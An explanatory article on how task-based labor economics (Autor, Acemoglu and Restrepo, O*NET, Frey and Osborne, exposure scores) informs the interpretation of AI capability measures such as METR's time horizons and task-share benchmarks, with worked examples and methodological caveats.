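# What Task-Based Labor Economics Reveals About Measuring AI Capability by Task Completion

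## What do economists mean by tasks and jobs, and why does it matter for measuring AI?

In task-based labor economics, economists treat work as a collection of tasks and study which worker or machine performs each one. A task is a unit of work that produces an identifiable output, such as a contract clause or a reconciled account. A job is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. Economists developed this approach, largely since the early 2000s, to explain how computers had affected wages and employment. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence now report its progress in similar units, by how long a task an AI system can finish or what share of a set of work tasks it can do. Economists have also learned where adding tasks back up into jobs leads to errors, and those lessons apply to interpreting the AI results.

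Take the job of a data scientist, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, divide into five parts:

1. Define the business question.
2. Find and fetch the data needed to answer it.
3. Build an analysis pipeline.
4. Draft a report.
5. Present the findings.

Suppose a software vendor tells an employer that AI can do four of these five tasks, or 80%. The employer still needs to know which task remains. If it is the presentation, someone who did not do the analysis has to understand it well enough to answer questions about it. If it is fetching the data, a person has to step in between the question and the analysis every time. The percentage also doesn't measure hours, since the four tasks might fill nine-tenths of the data scientist's week or a third of it. And "can do" might mean that AI hands over finished work, or that it produces a draft the data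 scientist has to check line by line.

Economists say that AI automates a task when it completes the task with no person taking part. AI augments a task when a person does it with AI help, or requests the AI's output and checks it. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI fetches the data and builds the pipeline unsupervised, then drafts a report for the data scientist to check. The data scientist defines the question and presents the findings unaided. In the same week's work, AI therefore has a part in three of the five tasks (60%) and automates two of them (40%).

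### From skills to tasks

Labor economists used to explain changes in pay mainly with the canonical model, which has two groups of workers, high-skilled and low-skilled, and technology that makes one or both groups more productive. The model fit the correlation economists had found, that firms and industries that adopted computers employed more college graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that calling this "skill-biased" technical change labels the correlation without explaining it, and they looked for the cause by asking what computers do.

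They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed instructions, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them down as code, even when most adults find the task easy. They also divided tasks into cognitive and manual, which gave four groups, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
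| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

To test the predictions, Autor and colleagues combined census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook whose examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They ranked work on each kind of task against the 1960 distribution, which set that year's average at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points, while the average for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, rose by 11.5. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest and appeared among workers at every level of education. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated labor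 from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose titles had stayed the same, which would not show up in a count of job titles.

The contents of the table have aged. Legal writing counted as nonroutine because nobody could write out the rules for it, but an AI system that learns from examples does not need those rules. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) notes that GPT-4-class models have reached passing scores on the bar exam. The order in which economists ask their questions has aged better. They first ask what the machine does, task by task, and only then what happens to the worker.

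Autor and colleagues also warned against judging machines too strictly. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out money. An evaluation that penalizes AI whenever it works differently from a person could therefore understate how much work AI will take over.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built a more general model in *Skills, tasks and technologies* (2011). Its central distinction is between skills, which are a worker's stock of capabilities, and tasks, which are the work to which the worker applies them (Autor, *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, 2013). The model ranks tasks from simplest to most complex and divides them among workers of low, middle and high skill, with each group doing the tasks it can do at the lowest cost. If machines take over tasks in the middle, as computers did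 with much clerical work, middle-skilled workers have to move to simpler or more complex tasks, at which they are less productive. Their wages can then fall while total output rises. The canonical model could not produce that result, because in it better technology raised the earnings of both skilled and unskilled workers.

### How tasks pass between workers and machines

Much current work on AI and employment rests on a version of the model that Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, introduces it with a car: to produce one, a firm has to design it, procure parts, assemble them and weld them. For each task the firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and picks the cheaper. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, write the resulting cost of a task *x* as

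$$p(x)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{A_k\,\psi_k(x)},\ \frac{w_g}{A_g\,\psi_g(x)}\right\}$$

where the minimum runs over capital and every group of workers *g*. Here *w* is the group's wage, each ψ is the productivity of capital or of that group at this particular task, each *A* is productivity across all tasks, and a unit of capital costs 1. To put invented numbers on it, a worker who earns $40 an hour and writes two summaries an hour costs $20 a summary. Software that produces an equally good summary for $5 gets the task. Software that produces one for $25 does not, however impressive it is.

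Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively in its Japanese plants but much less in India. The robots were probably just as capable in both countries, but Indian labor was much cheaper. A test of AI capability gives information about the machine's productivity, but an employer deciding whether to use the machine also needs other information, such as the cost of labor.

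When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that task, which economists call the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, and the saving can raise demand for the work that people still do, which they call the productivity effect. The two effects can differ in size. A machine that costs barely less than the worker displaces as much labor as a very cheap one, but it saves little money and so does little to raise demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

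New tasks for people counteract the displacement caused by automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated large effects when they compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Where automation took 10% of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. Where new tasks added 10%, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together accounted for between 67% and 84% of the change in the wage structure across groups. The chapter's model is much less successful at explaining the total shift in demand. The workforce became much better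 educated over the period, which should have raised the relative pay of less-educated workers. Once the calculation allows for this, about 82% of the shift in relative demand for labor remains unexplained.

A 10% loss of tasks in these estimates also differs from a 10% score on an AI test. The loss is work that firms had already moved to machines, weighted by its importance in production, while the score covers work that firms might move.

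The model usually treats tasks as fixed in advance and technologically independent, as Demirer and colleagues point out. Technological independence means that the way one task gets done doesn't affect how well somebody can do the next, although tasks are still connected through demand, so cheaper welding makes assembly more valuable. A data scientist, for example, is assumed to be equally productive at presenting findings whether she ran the analysis herself or received it from software. Because tasks are fixed in advance, the firm can choose who does each task but not where one ends and another begins. These assumptions do little harm for a welding robot, which Restrepo treats as a perfect substitute for a person at one narrow task. They are riskier for work in which each part draws on what somebody learned while doing the part before.

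### What O*NET lists and what it leaves out

Many researchers who estimate AI's reach across the economy take their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the successor to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Gupta and Kumar count 18,796 task statements in version 30.2, which also includes ratings of each task's importance and relevance to its occupation.

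O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists* describes the occupation as turning raw data into meaningful information. A careers site reprints the task statements on a page also called *Data Scientists*. They include analyzing large sets of data, applying sampling techniques, cleaning raw data, comparing models, creating charts and presenting results to management. The page lists the statements alphabetically, so "analyze" comes first and "clean" comes fourth, although a data scientist has to clean raw data before analyzing it.

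O*NET does not record the order in which people perform tasks. Demirer and colleagues needed that order for their research, so they used a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence, and had a language model generate an order for the tasks in each O*NET occupation. The generated orders substantially matched documented processes and logs of real work, but they are still reconstructions. O*NET also does not record how tasks depend on each other. For example, it lists data cleaning and modeling as separate entries, without indicating that a mistake in the cleaning can ruin the model.

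Measures attached to an occupation also leave out the particular workplace. Autor notes that any such measure ignores differences among the people in the occupation and gives a static picture of work that employers keep rearranging. A data scientist at a hospital and one at a retailer share an entry, though much of their usefulness comes from knowing that hospital's records or that retailer's customers.

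These gaps matter more because experiments on AI at work have a similar bias. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) rated tasks on what knowledge they require, how clear their goals are, how much they and other tasks depend on each other, and how much context they need. More than 70% of the experimental studies it reviewed concerned simple, well-defined tasks. Most of this evidence therefore concerns work that stands on its own, which is also the kind that a list of separate statements describes best.

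O*NET is still a reasonable choice because it covers the whole economy and anyone can check a result against it. Autor criticizes its vague scales at length, but he still found that measures drawn from it and its predecessor can be powerful proxies for the tasks in an occupation. He urged his colleagues to converge on shared measures instead of each inventing their own.

### Four claims about AI and work

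Measures of AI at work fall into two groups. Task-length measures give the time humans take to complete tasks that evaluators predict an AI system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The main example is the time horizon published by the research group METR. Task-share measures give the fraction of a set of tasks that AI can do, or does as well as an expert. Examples include exposure scores for occupations and OpenAI's GDPval test.

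Readers of both kinds of result tend to confuse four claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that AI can do a task, such as producing an acceptable report when given instructions and materials. Tests of AI on separate tasks provide direct evidence about this claim.

AI can do a job if it can produce everything the job requires and the pieces fit together. The data scientist's report has to answer the question the business asked, using relevant data. A person might still assign the work and check the results.

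An AI system works autonomously when it does a whole job without a person choosing, connecting or checking the tasks. Gupta and Kumar argue that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, have begun to do this. They imagine an analyst who finds that AI can do 80% of a paralegal's tasks but still considers the occupation safe, because somebody must decide which clause to research first and when to consult a partner. They argue that an agent that plans its own work takes over that coordination too. If they are right, the share of tasks AI can do understates its capability. Their scores can't test this claim, however, because they score each O*NET statement separately, with deductions for words such as "negotiate" or "diagnose", and so don't measure how well AI coordinates the tasks.

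AI can change output or employment even if it cannot do any whole job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments where workers used AI for part of their work. A very capable system may also change neither, because these effects depend on firms and markets as well as on what AI can do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also point out that exposure scores assess whether automating a task is feasible, but do not account for the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether, and how fast, an employer automates it.

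## How does task length become a measure of AI capability?

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The post observed that AI agents often had the skills for each step of a piece of work but struggled to string many steps together. Longer tasks tend to contain more steps, so length seemed a promising way to tell weak systems from strong ones. Length also offers a common scale for different tests. Percentage scores become uninformative once most systems get nearly everything right, and they can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces the old one.

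### Timing people and testing AI

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second to about 30 hours.

| Time for a skilled person | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
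| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

METR timed people on most of the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI and worked as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length.

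The AI system then attempts each task several times without help, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. When a task is exactly that long, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two lowers the predicted odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. METR also gives the formula rearranged to find the horizon at any other success rate:

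$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR counts work as a long task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems, for example, is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand. A time horizon therefore reflects some of the dependence between pieces of work that O*NET's separate task statements leave out, provided the pieces fall within one task.

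### What a 50% horizon implies at higher success rates

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below 40 hours, or about 8 hours. The same calculation gives the other rows.

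| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 95% | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the slope is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, and the table uses the same ratio.

If the slope stays the same as the system improves, the horizons in every row double together. The 99% horizon would then need between seven and eight doublings to grow from 12 minutes to 40 hours. That would take about four and a half years if horizons doubled every seven months, or two and a half years if they doubled every four. So the horizon at high reliability can be short even when progress is fast, and an employer who needs 99% reliability would still wait years longer than one who can use a system that fails half the time.

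Nobody has measured the last row for a real system. METR (2026) estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The logistic curve also fits short tasks poorly, because AI systems occasionally fail very easy ones. METR tested how much this matters by refitting the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. This change could only raise the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which made the model look better on long tasks and worse on medium ones.

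A system with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what an employer can gain by running the system again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success seven times out of eight. But if the system always fails on a third of the tasks, no number of attempts can solve more than two-thirds of them.

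### From 50 minutes to the limits of the test

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

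In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for the time horizon was still 196 days measured since 2019, but 131 days measured since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The revision also changed the estimated horizons of unchanged models, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR attributed these shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

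The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. AI systems soon reached tasks of this length. In January, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the task set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

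On November 20, 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

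Training may explain part of this difference. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's original tasks also had to be checkable by a program, which made them practical for testing AI. Similar tasks are practical for training AI for the same reason, so progress on them may be faster than progress on work in general.

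### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. It doesn't mean that an AI system can work unattended for two hours, which is the first misreading on a list that Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published in January 2026. AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a system might finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Running for days on a task a person would finish in an hour would not give a system a horizon of days.

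A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an employer can hand over every task shorter than two hours. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the work automated, because a better system might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

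Small differences between models' time horizons mean little because the estimates are so uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since models tend to fail on the same tasks, but he saw no point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead.

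The figure also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. Using the same method in other fields, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Very long horizons are also hard to define. A person on a three-year project normally talks to a manager and colleagues, whereas METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and involved no conversation. Kwa therefore thinks there is no correct answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could replace the employee entirely or that it could do the project with the usual feedback from a manager. The system would have the autonomy to do a whole job only in the first case, since somebody would still be directing it in the second.

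### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In the economists' model, each group of workers has its own productivity at a task, and so do machines. METR measures how difficult a task is for AI by how long it takes one group, professionals new to the project. This works only to the extent that tasks that take those people longer are also harder for AI.

A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer about half an hour. METR accepts this and advises people to read its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. The AI's performance on these problems fit its measured horizon when METR used the contractors' times.

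For METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall, but less well at some lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems passed it. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

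This is a serious problem for comparing early models, but a smaller one for the long-term trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their largest corrections apply to systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which the leading models passed long ago. They also estimated each system's general ability without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, those scores almost matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The trend beyond 30 hours is harder to judge, because METR's earlier set had no tasks that long. The line could flatten or steepen again there, and the evidence from shorter tasks can't rule out either.

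Errors in the human times affect the level of a horizon more than its growth. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after many hours suggests that the task is longer than the successful times imply. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

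METR's own analysis of noisy times suggests the opposite. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within four times. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Dropping the publicly available tasks also cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning problems. Because the adjustments are this large and go in both directions, it is unwise to treat any single model's horizon as accurate to within a factor of two.

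METR replies to such criticism that the growth rate was always the important result. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach a given length 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at the original seven-month pace. This defense is strong against errors that affect all tasks equally but weaker against errors that grow with task length, since those would also change the doubling time. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and Kwa reports a colleague's concern that consistent mistakes in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, but the public data are not enough to tell whether it did.

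To check whether METR's tasks were too tidy, Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed during the task. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But it improved at a similar rate on the tidier and messier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This counts against the idea that AI is only getting better at neat exercises. It is limited evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messier tasks had clear instructions and a program that could score the result.

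The link between human time and AI success is often weaker outside software. METR found only a low correlation for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, OpenAI found that the price paid for freelance programming tasks, which should reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed at them. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. If success barely falls as tasks get longer, the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time is a poor measure of its capability. A slight improvement could move that length from minutes to days while hardly changing the system's chance of success on any particular task.

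### Why hasn't AI automated most ten-minute work?

In *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why people still do most ten-minute work if AI can do tasks that take people hours. Such an AI should be able to do ten-minute tasks easily, and a great deal of office work seems to consist of them. The system in the example above, with its 40-hour horizon, would succeed on about 99% of ten-minute tasks.

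One answer is that the horizon was measured on software tasks. A clerk who moves figures between three old programs works by looking at a screen all day, and METR found that earlier models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work of this kind. If the same were true of this system, its horizon for such work would be between 24 minutes and an hour. Assuming the same slope, the system would succeed on about 68% to 83% of ten-minute tasks.

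Reliability also matters. At the 98% success rate that Kwa mentions, the example system's horizon is 27 minutes for software and less than a minute for the screen-based work. An employer can accept a lower rate if errors are easy to spot, but someone still has to look for them. Checking a ten-minute task might take five minutes, so the employer would save at most five minutes of work.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the choice of subject isn't the whole explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with extrapolations from METR's chart. One extrapolation put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios are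 a poor test of METR's method, because the 26.7 hours is a projection based on a different index of AI ability, not a METR measurement. The company figures are more informative, because even at firms that build AI and employ many programmers, the length of task that AI could complete four times out of five was roughly ten minutes.

Ten minutes of somebody's job is also often not a ten-minute task in METR's sense, because the work is bundled with everything else that person does. Suppose a manager asks a data scientist why last month's sales figure changed. She can answer in ten minutes because she built the pipeline and remembers that one region reported late. If newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as METR's contractors were, the same question would take a newcomer between 50 minutes and three hours. An AI system usually starts as a newcomer too, and explaining the background to it could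 take the data scientist longer than answering the question herself. A system with a long enough time horizon might manage the three-hour version by itself if the explanation is somewhere in the files. It would have more trouble if she had only heard about the late report in a meeting.

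## How are shares of tasks turned into claims about jobs?

A time horizon shows how well AI does at separate tasks, but not how much of anybody's job those tasks make up. Researchers who want to know that usually score each task in a job for what AI can do with it, give each task a weight, and add up the results:

$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,s_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

Here *s* is the score of a task, between 0 and 1, *w* is its weight, and *E* is the score of the whole job.

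Suppose a data scientist's job has ten tasks. A task scores 1 if AI could at least halve the time it takes, ½ if AI could do so only with software that nobody has built yet, and 0 otherwise. The scores and hours below are invented.

| Task | Score | Share of her week |
|---|---|---|
| Clean raw data | 1 | 10% |
| Build the analysis pipeline | 1 | 8% |
| Draft the report | 1 | 4% |
| Make charts | 1 | 3% |
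| Fetch data from company systems | ½ | 15% |
| Compare models | ½ | 6% |
| Monitor models already in use | ½ | 4% |
| Agree on the business question with managers | 0 | 20% |
| Advise colleagues | 0 | 20% |
| Present the findings | 0 | 10% |

If every task counts equally, the job scores 5.5 out of 10, or 55%. If each task counts in proportion to the time it takes, the score is 37.5%, because she spends half her week talking to people.

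The sum is linear, so the amount each task adds does not depend on whether AI can do the others. If AI became able to present the findings, the time-weighted score would rise by 10 points, whether AI could already do all nine of the other tasks or none of them.

To make a claim about the labor market, researchers often then choose a cut-off, such as 50%, and count everyone whose occupation scores above it. At that cut-off, all data scientists would count as exposed if tasks were weighted equally, but none would if tasks were weighted by time.

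### 47% or 9% of American jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used a cut-off of this kind to estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. The 47% figure is the best-known number in the debate about automation.

Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they thought machines could do all its tasks. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings of things that were difficult for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization, and 47% of employment was in occupations with a probability above 70%. The model also reproduced the hand labels accurately, which was evidence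 that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that they were right.

This method gives every worker in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different work. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities were related to those tasks, and to characteristics such as education and firm size, and then predicted a probability for each worker. At the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of American workers were at high risk.

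Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of computerization, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of them worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, but only 4% worked with neither.

The two studies differed in whether they applied the probabilities to an occupation or to a person. They shared the same view of what machines could do, since Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Most jobs in the original estimates had a probability close to zero or one. In the new estimates, many more were in between and so fell below the cut-off.

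The 9% figure may be too low. Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data behind them, so some of the drop may come from the method and not from real differences between workers. Under the cut-off, a worker at 65% also counts as no more at risk than a worker at 5%.

Neither number was a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they also suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, which made it easy to mistake them for a forecast. Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why fewer jobs might disappear than their estimate suggested: firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labor elsewhere.

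### What it means for a task to be exposed

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied the task-by-task approach to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time a person needs for tasks and work activities from O*NET, with no loss of quality that the recipient of the work would notice or care about.

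| Class | Meaning | Score in the main measure |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | Additional software built on the model could halve the time | ½ |
| E3 | Halving the time would also require the ability to handle images | ½ |

The half score allows for the investment that the extra software would require. Eloundou and colleagues then averaged the scores for each occupation, giving tasks labeled "core" in O*NET twice the weight of those labeled "supplemental".

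On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The result depends heavily on the extra software. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in only about 1.8% of jobs. Including current and likely future software raised that share to just over 46%.

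These figures measure exposure, not the probability that AI will replace someone. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact, without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. A task's score of ½ means that somebody would have to build software first, not that the task has a 50% chance of automation. A job can score 50% because half its tasks score 1 and the rest score 0, or because all of them score ½. The difference matters to an employer deciding what to do this year, because in the second case every task still needs software that somebody would have to build.

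A task with a full score may still take half as long as before. If AI exactly halved the time for the four tasks that score 1 in the example, the data scientist would save one-eighth of her week. If someone also built the missing software, she would save a quarter. Her exposure score is 37.5% or 55%, depending on the weights, so it is a poor guide to the hours she would save.

Eloundou and colleagues were unsure whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, because some tasks depend on earlier ones and a list may leave out skills that the job tacitly requires. They wrote that if the breakdown does not represent how most work is done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

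### How much should each task count?

Eloundou and colleagues noticed that when they ignored how important each task was, barbers came out as reasonably exposed. A barber can get a high score if bookkeeping counts as much as cutting hair.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used O*NET's surveys to estimate better weights. The surveys ask workers how often they do each task, and Bouquet and Sheffi converted the answers into times per year, such as 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". Each task's weight is its share of the occupation's total. The average occupation in their data had 29 tasks, and the three most frequent made up about 31% of the total weight. With equal weights, any three tasks would make up only about 10%.

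These weights can mislead because O*NET does not record how long a task takes. Suppose the data scientist spends two minutes checking a dashboard every working hour and, four times a year, spends three eight-hour days rebuilding a forecasting model. Weighting by frequency gives the dashboard 520 times the weight of the model, even though the dashboard takes 69 hours a year and the model takes 96.

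Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledged that their weights might understate rare but lengthy work, and tested how much this could matter. If nonroutine tasks took twice as long as routine ones, the original weights would still explain 86% of the variation in the corrected weights, but only 56% if nonroutine tasks took five times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one. That seems optimistic for office work, where one person may spend a minute on one task and a week on another.

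Researchers also have to decide whether to weight work by time or by pay. Bouquet and Sheffi estimated that the class of tasks that needs extra software made up 42% of labor but about 51% of wages, because better-paid people do more of them. Both are reasonable measures of how much work is exposed, but an official planning retraining would probably want the share of labor, and an investor the share of wages.

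### Who decides what AI can do?

The scores in the formula are judgments, and raters differ. The human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time for a task. Each said yes for only about 15% of tasks, so labeling tasks at random at that rate would have produced agreement on roughly three-quarters of them. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22. On the main measure, they agreed much better about whole occupations, where disagreements about separate tasks can partly cancel out.

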